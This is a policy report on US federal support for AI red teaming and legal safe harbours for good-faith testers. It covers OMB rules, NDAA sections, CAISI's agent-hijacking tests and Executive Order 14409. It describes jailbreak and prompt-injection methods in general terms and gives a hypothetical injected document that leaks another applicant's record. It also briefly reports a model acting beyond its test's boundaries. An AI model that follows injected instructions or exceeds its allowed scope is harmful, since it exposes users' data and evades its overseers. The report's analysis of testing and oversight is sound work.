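# US government support for AI red teaming, and legal safe harbours for good-faith researchers

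## What AI red teaming is and who can punish a tester

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an artificial intelligence system to find its flaws before someone hostile does. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, or plant instructions in a web page to see whether an AI assistant that reads the page will follow them. AI companies test their own models this way, the US government does some red teaming, and academics and hobbyists do a good deal of it uninvited. Uninvited testers in the United States face legal uncertainty because a good test can closely resemble conduct that computer crime law, copyright law or a company's terms of service forbids. The main policy questions are whether the federal government should require, fund or carry out such testing, especially on the AI systems in its own networks, and what legal protection outsiders would need to take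 part safely.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept the colours in the simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, with teams playing the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to counter groupthink. By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, "red teaming" could mean challenging a plan's assumptions or, more narrowly, breaking into a network to show that it can be done. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted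 the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

In computer security, a red team works with permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, defines it as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", as quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025). NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more loosely, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with the developer, and omits the word "authorized". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extends the term further, to outsiders who test released systems with or without anyone's explicit consent. Much of the legal trouble arises because the term now also covers people whom nobody hired, while US computer intrusion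 law depends on whether access was authorized.

Testers' work is often mundane. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an exercise in which testers learn what a model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy until a prompt works. Some specialists find this too narrow. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should include the ordinary software around the model. Majumdar and colleagues criticise the field for focusing on single models and neglecting the larger systems and people around them. Either change would move testers beyond the chat window into the connected databases, accounts and servers, where their legal exposure is greater.

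In this report, "AI red teaming" means testing an AI model and the system built around it. The term can also mean using AI to attack something else, such as a company's network. This report sets that second sense aside, although it raises some of the same legal questions. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on frontier AI. One of them, in Michigan, requires large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", a phrase that a nervous researcher could read as describing her own scanning tools.

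### Four kinds of tester

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide testers' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model and see what changes.

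A developer's own staff can test with white-box access, but their employer decides which findings to release. Developers advertise their results, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that they do not release reproducible evaluations, so outsiders cannot check them. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employee red teamers had little training in linguistic, sociocultural, legal or ethical matters. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's response to such gaps, an alliance in which universities and regional experts work with the company.

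Contracted testers get some of the access that insiders have, but give up some of their freedom to speak. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms. For GPT-5, the company gave outside assessors early versions of the model. Those working on cyber and biological risks could test with the safety measures on and off, and several organizations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts count the outputs of any unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, so testers can't release their own findings about such a model without its approval. OpenAI pays assessors who want payment, and the payment never depends on their results.

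Such review can have small effects that are still worth knowing about. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss. At OpenAI's request, METR cut a passage comparing the published paper with a confidential earlier draft. The comparison had helped show how OpenAI acted on one of METR's recommendations. METR kept all its conclusions and disclosed the cut.

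Testers also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners, testing with custom configurations, had found cases where a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

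Government testers have access that outsiders don't. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre, models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The public learns little about the results. The centre, since renamed, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

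An independent researcher has no job or contract with the developer or operator, and usually has the same access as any customer. According to Charnock and colleagues, this limits her because a deployed model's safeguards hide what it could do without them, and usage caps may leave her with too few trials for a statistically sound result. Longpre and colleagues report from experience that when a request fails, a researcher may not know whether the model declined, a separate filter caught her input, or the interface cut off the reply. But she tests the system people actually use, and she can publish without a developer's approval. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found after release, including weaknesses in languages with little training text and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customization service.

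An organization can move between these roles. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, generally won't withhold a security vulnerability in a public system for more than 60 days after telling the developer, unless both sides agree to wait. But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes an exception for work done under privileged access, where a non-disclosure agreement may prevent Transluce from following the policy.

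### What testers look for

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A tester may present a forbidden request as part of a story, split it into innocent-looking pieces or translate it into another language. This can work because models learn to refuse through training, which cannot cover every way of making a request.

A prompt injection attack places instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded file. The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the file's contents as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. It may therefore carry out a command hidden in the file, even against the user's wishes. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is trying to get forbidden output, the user may not know that anything has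 happened.

Data extraction means getting a system to reveal information it should withhold. A model can repeat passages of its training text, including personal details, and attackers can also extract information from a database or tool connected to the model. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* gives the example of hackers extracting data that a model can access through a third party's plugin. Prompt injection is one way to extract data.

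What a test uncovers can matter more in law than the technique used. A security flaw lets someone reach data or functions they should not reach. A trustworthiness flaw is a fault in what the model says or does, such as bias or dangerous advice, and can appear without any intrusion. The same jailbreak can expose either kind: a trustworthiness flaw if the model produces racist abuse, or a security flaw if it reveals a stranger's address. Practitioners disagree about where the boundary lies. Transluce groups "universal jailbreaks", which broadly defeat a model's safeguards, with security vulnerabilities, and classes most other problems of model behaviour, from flattery to hate speech, as "behavioral flaws". Its test depends partly on whether a specific technical fix exists, and many behavioural faults have none.

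Most existing legal protection covers only research into security flaws. In 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against computer intrusion. HackerOne (2024), a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws), warned that this left a potential gap for people testing AI for bias, discrimination or toxic content. A year and a half later, HackerOne (2025) still described those researchers as exposed. Company promises can have the same limit. IBM's (2025) safe harbour, for example, refers to testing "a security flaw or vulnerability". The gap matters more because researchers have no assurance that prompting a model will never count as intrusion.

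### Good faith and safe harbour

Good-faith research is testing designed to find and correct flaws while avoiding harm, not to extort or exploit. Under the Justice Department's definition, the tester must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a manner designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. The Department took that language from a Library of Congress copyright rulemaking, Krebs on Security reported. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to research on any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy would normally disallow, so it also covers trustworthiness flaws.

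A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects a person from legal action or penalty if they meet stated conditions. A legislature can enact one, and a company can offer one through a statement like HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, declaring that it regards good-faith research on its systems as authorized and will not take legal action over it. Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers to promise not to sue over such research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing it (a technical safe harbour).

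### Who can act against a tester

Federal prosecutors can charge testers under the CFAA, and state prosecutors can charge them under state computer crime laws. The Justice Department's 2022 policy restrains only federal prosecutors, and the Department can withdraw it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* explains that the policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, so private parties can still sue.

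The model's developer is one of those parties, and it can also rely on its terms of service. Usage policies generally prohibit prompts that draw out undesirable content, and Longpre and colleagues point out that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. A successful jailbreak is therefore almost by definition a breach of contract.

The system's operator is the organization that deploys the model, such as a bank, hospital or public agency. It has its own terms, is responsible for the data behind the system, and can sue a tester or call the police. Its interests may differ from the developer's; for example, a developer might welcome a bug report that the operator finds embarrassing.

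A cloud host owns or manages the machines an AI system runs on. It has rules for their use, and its security staff may see a test as an attack. Permission from the developer or the operator does not necessarily cover the host's machines.

A copyright owner can invoke Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against a tester. The section bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The owner may be the developer, or the maker of another program in the system whom the tester has never heard of.

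Finally, the platform that provides the tester's account can close it without going to court. Longpre and colleagues report that this has happened to researchers working in good faith, without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A researcher who loses access to a leading model this way also loses it for all her other work.

A promise from one of these parties does not bind the rest. For this reason, GitHub, which hosts software projects, shares the substance of a bug bounty report with an affected third party only after that party has promised not to pursue the researcher. HackerOne began offering a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, and companies that adopt it agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). This support is useful, but it does not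 prevent third parties from suing.

### An example: the benefits chatbot

A government benefits agency offers the public a chatbot that answers questions about claims. The chatbot runs on a commercial model in a contractor's cloud. A university researcher, who has no contract with the agency, the contractor or the model's developer, opens an account and takes four steps.

- (a) She uses jailbreak prompts to see whether the chatbot will give answers that it is supposed to refuse.
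- (b) She uploads a document containing hidden instructions. The chatbot reads the document, follows the instructions and returns another applicant's record.
- (c) After a ban on her account, she opens a second one.
- (d) She publishes what she did and what she found.

Here, the agency is the operator and the contractor is the cloud host. The developer probably owns the copyright in the model's software, though other firms may own other parts of the system. In step (a), the researcher looks for trustworthiness flaws. Step (b) reveals a security flaw and displays a stranger's personal information on her screen. In step (c), she only regains access and finds no new flaw. By step (d), she no longer needs to access anyone's computer.

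## How the federal government tests AI systems today

Federal rules required the benefits agency in the example to test its chatbot and obtain a security approval before opening it to the public. The AI-specific rules did not require anyone to test it by attacking it. Newer laws covering military systems list jailbreaks and prompt injection as threats, but the Pentagon has until 2027 and 2028 to finish much of the work. Government testers get access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mainly when the developers agree to provide it.

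### A civilian system, from purchase to operation

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, set most of the civilian rules in two memoranda of April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* governs how they buy it. Both replaced Biden-era memoranda, and in both OMB presses agencies to adopt AI quickly and to manage its risks. The procurement memo does not cover common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests text, or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative.

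If the agency advertised for its chatbot after the end of September 2025, when the procurement memo began to apply to new contracts, it first had to bring together staff from fields such as security, privacy, law and purchasing to list the likely risks. While comparing products, it was supposed to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, where practicable. It had a firmer duty once bids arrived. Under the memo, an agency "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" to learn what they can and cannot do. OMB also tells agencies to consider building a test environment inside their own networks for this purpose. The agency could comply by testing for jailbreaks and prompt injection, or equally by checking whether the chatbot gets office opening hours right.

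The contract determines how much testing the agency can do later. It must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide "the access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation. The agency must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see, so that the vendor cannot tune the product to the test. "Independent" means independent of the vendor, and the memo gives outside researchers no role. The vendor may do the testing itself if the agency watches closely and asks for results detailed enough for someone else to verify. The contract must not stop the agency from disclosing the vendor's test methods and results internally. No similar rule protects public disclosure, so a contract could still keep the results from the people who use the chatbot.

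Agencies have heavier duties for what OMB calls high-impact AI. The use memo defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that a system meets the definition if, for example, it determines whether someone remains eligible for benefits. A chatbot that only answers questions about claims may well not meet it, because somebody else makes the decision. Yet the chatbot in the example revealed another applicant's record without deciding anything. OMB's description of the risks from using AI excludes risks to the privacy and security of data that agencies feed into a model, which leaves them to general security and privacy rules. The amount of mandatory testing thus depends on how much decisions rely on a system's output,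 and a system with little influence on decisions may get little testing even if it is connected to sensitive files.

If the chatbot counts as high-impact, the agency must test it before deployment in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". Many agencies cannot see the code, model or training data of a product they buy, so they must use black-box methods, such as querying the service and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development checks the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

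Every AI system that an agency runs as an information system, high-impact or not, also needs an authorization to operate before deployment. This is a senior official's decision to accept the system's security risks, and the requirement for ordinary software long predates chatbots. It is the step most likely to involve an actual attack. NIST's standard security baselines call for penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, on systems with the highest security rating. (That rating reflects the damage a breach could do and is separate from OMB's "high-impact" label.) But a penetration test can examine the servers and accounts around a model without including any hostile prompts. The use memo advises agencies to update their authorization processes for AI as necessary and leaves the details to them.

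After launch, the agency must keep testing a high-impact system where feasible, and people must periodically review it for problems with performance or security. The agency must also give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate. This requirement is the closest thing in the use memo to an invitation for outsiders to report flaws, but it doesn't give them the legal protection that a vulnerability disclosure policy can. If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it.

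An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. An agency could therefore expose a chatbot to real users and attackers before completing all the mandatory tests.

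Adversarial testing is therefore optional at every step the two memoranda add for AI. The use memo mentions "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" once, in a list of ways that risks can arise. The procurement memo mentions red teaming only in a footnote, as an example of general standards work that falls outside its scope. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the governance tools needed to turn high-level principles into workable structures and procedures. For red teaming, one such tool would be a common federal procedure for attacking a model before launch, which OMB's memoranda do not contain.

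### Defence systems

OMB's memoranda do not apply to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, weapons and military command. Much of the law governing the Pentagon's AI comes instead from the annual defence authorization act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, and four of its sections directly concern red teaming.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1507 of the act bars the Secretary of Defense from eliminating certain "cyber assessment capabilities or red teams" that support operational testing without giving Congress a specified certification. This makes existing teams harder to cut, but other policies determine whether they work on AI.

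US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) comes closest to requiring AI red teaming. It directs the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide AI security policy that addresses prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers). The policy must also include standards for testing and auditing AI systems to make sure they resist manipulation. Showing that a system resists jailbreaks would seem to require attempting some, but the section leaves the methods to the department and doesn't specify who should attack the systems or how often.

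US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, adversarial tampering and theft, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The Pentagon must then write the requirements into its procurement rules or take similar action, weighing the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress set a deadline for a progress update but not for the framework itself.

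US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) imposes the broadest testing duty. A team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must create a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, including performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The framework must also let the Pentagon rely on other agencies' assessments, which could save it from repeating work by the Commerce Department's CAISI. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the department a year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems used solely for research or testing do not count.

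| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | June 1, 2026 |
| 1512 | Adopt the AI security policy | June 16, 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current security practices and gaps | August 31, 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish assessing major systems | January 1, 2028 |

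The first four deadlines have passed, but these sections require the Pentagon only to report to congressional committees, not to publish anything, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether it delivered on time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) ran into this problem in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI. The Pentagon had to set up a related steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, but at the end of June no public material showed whether the committee existed.

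The same commentary criticises the design of section 1533. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, while the Pentagon has about eighteen months just to write the framework. The 500-user threshold could also exclude some of the most powerful systems if only a few specialists can use them. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, adds to the timing problem by giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they can bring in the most advanced models rapidly. The revised processes are due about eight months before the framework for assessing the models bought through them.

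The Pentagon's leadership also favors speed. Its January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it set up a board to remove barriers to AI adoption. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, concludes that the department may carry out section 1533 with less emphasis on safety than the text suggests. He sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity. If he is right, testing for security flaws has better prospects than testing for trustworthiness flaws.

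Intelligence agencies are exempt from OMB's risk practices for high-impact AI, but Congress gave them a separate testing duty in Section 6603. It requires testing standards for common uses of AI, covering performance and qualities such as safety, fairness and lawfulness.

The fiscal 2027 act may add a channel for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House and Senate drafts included provisions on such reporting in July 2026, along with measures to promote competition in AI procurement and the use of AI agents at scale. Negotiators could still change any of these.

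### The Pentagon's medical pilot

The Pentagon tried red teaming with a crowd before Congress passed these sections. In January 2025 it announced the results of a pilot run by Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, under the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme. According to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025), more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the department. They compared three popular language models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot, two possible uses in military medicine. The exercise produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

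The Pentagon's release, reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, adds that participants came from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. It also mentions an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, that offered a financial bounty. Recruiting medical staff made sense for these uses because a clinician can spot when a summary omits a drug allergy, which a security specialist might miss.

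Each of the 800 findings is only a report that something may be wrong, although CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) dropped the word "potential" from its headline. The total does not show how many findings were duplicates, how serious they were or how often the models went wrong, so it cannot support a claim that any model was or was not safe enough to use. It does show that a department can gather many leads from its own staff without exposing those staff to the legal risks an uninvited tester would run.

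The exercise's more lasting product may be the benchmark datasets that the Pentagon expected to build from it and use to evaluate future vendors and tools. A benchmark turns past successful attacks into a standard test, which is useful for comparing products but does not cover new attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the Pentagon's current benchmarking as "vendor-led pilot programs" and proposes adding red teaming before deployment.

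### CAISI and its tests of agents

Unlike the systems described so far, which belong to the government or run on its behalf, frontier models belong to their developers. CAISI has no general legal power to demand them, so it works through agreements. It made its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include all the frontier developers.

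Some of the centre's early results became public, and they are among the better evidence for what government red teaming can add. They concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email, web browsers and files. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection.

In January 2025 the centre described an experiment on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test that gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated settings, such as a bank account or an office messaging system, and plants malicious instructions in the material they read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the centre and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to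 80%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, and those percentages don't describe current models. The gap between 11% and 81% still matters for the design of federal rules, because the same agent faced both the standard attacks and the better ones. An agency that ran only the standard attacks would have judged it fairly safe. This is a reason to doubt that a fixed benchmark, including one built from the Pentagon's medical pilot, can replace people who keep inventing attacks.

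A second case involved a product being prepared for public release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined conventional software flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past the product's protections about half the time. A capable attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

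*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that red teamers should examine the ordinary software around a model as well as the model, and this case supports that argument. Testers who only typed prompts, or who only looked for software bugs, would probably have missed the combination. The repair was quick partly because the testers had OpenAI's permission and direct contact with its engineers. An independent researcher who found the same flaws would have had neither, and showing that she could take over a live session would have put her at much greater legal risk.

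### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the White House moved towards a more formal system. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models". The benchmarking process would measure models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

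Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and work with officials to choose those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply to the government's access. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that an earlier version proposed 90 days, and that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the delay before public release can exceed 30 days.

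This testing differs from most of the red teaming in the earlier section. The benchmark measures what damage a model could do to other computers, but not necessarily how easily an attacker can jailbreak the model or hijack an agent built on it. A model with dangerous skills is more worrying if its safeguards are weak, but the order does not require tests of the safeguards. It also does not cover bias or dangerous medical advice. The NSA has a larger role than the civilian testers. It leads the work on the framework with the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, while the Commerce Department is consulted through NIST.

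The order also covers network defence, including a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds and distribute patches. A researcher who found a stranger's record in the system behind a chatbot might be able to report it there, but probably could not report a chatbot's racist answers, because the order describes the clearinghouse's subject as software vulnerabilities. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted computer crime.

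The Congressional Research Service identifies several weaknesses in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find serious problems. The order provides no new money. It also concentrates sensitive details about powerful models in federal systems, which makes those systems attractive targets. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that companies still have questions about what they would gain and give up by taking part.

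Officials finished the framework on time. Stanciuc (2026) reported on August 4 in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official had confirmed it was complete and that talks on next steps were under way. The administration did not publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. These include advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose developers were unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA anyway.

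Despite this omission, the government can test open models after release, because it does not need a developer's consent to download them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But the framework cannot give the government access to open models before release, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

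### Whether the framework is voluntary in practice

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Because of events that same month, many observers concluded that the government had created such a requirement anyway.

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone, not just foreigners, until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested the limited release,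 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the case most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which are the main powers of a licensing authority. He thinks no single step amounted to licensing, but that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could take a request as an order. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that the executive branch sometimes needs to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to doing it in secret, without clear authority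 from Congress or a way to challenge the decision in court.

Commentators with different politics reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and treated the events of June as confirmation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Its writer suspected that the administration was angrier with Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude, than afraid of the model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a broader pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

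The evidence supports part of this. The government did get one company to delay a release by asking, and it did force Anthropic's models off the market. But it forced the removal under export control law, which exists independently of the order. The order's disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models and does not limit the Commerce Department's other powers. The action against Anthropic also came about seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so it cannot have been a punishment for refusing to join. It may well work as a threat to companies now considering a refusal. Judging how far the framework depends on that threat would require knowing the framework's terms, what happens to developers who decline, and whether any have.

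Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of the developers it is inviting to take part. A company that hopes to sell its models to agencies also has a reason to cooperate, even if nobody threatens it.

Critics have also objected to the lack of binding rules. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, argues that the order contains the basics of a workable system but should have made participation mandatory. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) places the order in a longer pattern of governing through broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. These criticisms are compatible. A published rule that bound every developer would be more demanding on paper than the current framework, but a company could read it in advance and challenge it in court.

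Because of the secrecy, a developer's competitors, customers and outside evaluators also cannot tell what a government test covered, or whether a model that went through it is any harder to misuse. In October 2026, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American frontier models.

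## Options for federal support, and the case for and against each

The federal government could support AI red teaming in five main ways. It could require an independent test before an agency buys a system, build its own teams and laboratories, pay outsiders to test, hold open exercises, or set standards and leave companies to arrange the testing. Agencies already do a little of most of these, and they can combine several. The choice determines who attacks a system, what access they have, who learns the results, and whether anyone has to act on them.

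### Why the government might pay for testing

The simplest argument for federal support is that the government is responsible for its own networks. An applicant for benefits can't take her claim to a competing agency if she distrusts the chatbot, and the agency holds her records whether or not she uses the chatbot. Even so, the agency could make the vendor pay for the test instead of spending public money. The vendor would probably add the cost to its price, though, so the public would pay either way. If the agency arranges the test itself, it can at least choose the tester and see the full results.

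A second argument is that private companies do too little testing. A vendor pays the whole cost of a thorough test, but much of the benefit goes to people whose data stays private and to competitors who learn to fix the same flaw. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research guide from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argues similarly that in military and intelligence AI, problems such as connecting AI securely to old systems "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so remain "underfunded and under-explored".

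DARPA wrote this while inviting universities to join a programme, and its claim does not extend to ordinary jailbreak testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all helped run public competitions in which outsiders attack their models. Private testing is more likely to fall short for something like the benefits chatbot. A serious flaw there may come from how one contractor connected a model to one agency's files, and few people outside that agency would gain from finding it.

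Some tests also require classified knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon's own staff to do its red teaming because they know its missions and the classified threats, and outside vendors are unlikely to match that knowledge in full. Other tests would be illegal for anyone but the government to run. But testing a benefits chatbot requires little classified knowledge or special legal authority, and cleared contractors can also read classified reports.

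### Requiring a test before purchase

The strictest option would require independent parties to red team high-risk AI systems before executive branch agencies acquire them and while the agencies use them. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, proposed this in *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the administration taking office in January 2025. NIST or a similar body would write standards extending the requirement to relevant contractors.

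MITRE proposed that the administration survey existing red teams and announce the coming mandates in its first 100 days. Within six months, agencies would begin independent testing and share results across the government and, where feasible, with trusted companies. By the end of the first year, a new information-sharing centre would publish as much as it could. The administration did not adopt the mandate, and OMB's 2025 memoranda left adversarial testing optional.

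In the memo, MITRE expressly declines to discuss funding and does not specify who must fix the flaws that testers find. For the benefits chatbot, a contract could require the contractor to fix flaws before launch and pay for a second test. But some flaws would be in the commercial model, and its developer may not retrain it for one customer. The contractor would then have to add a filter or cut the chatbot's access to applicants' files.

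The mandate could also miss the chatbot, as the current rules may. MITRE defines "high-risk" by reference to the categories OMB used at the time, which covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. A mandate that also depended on what data a system can access would cover the chatbot.

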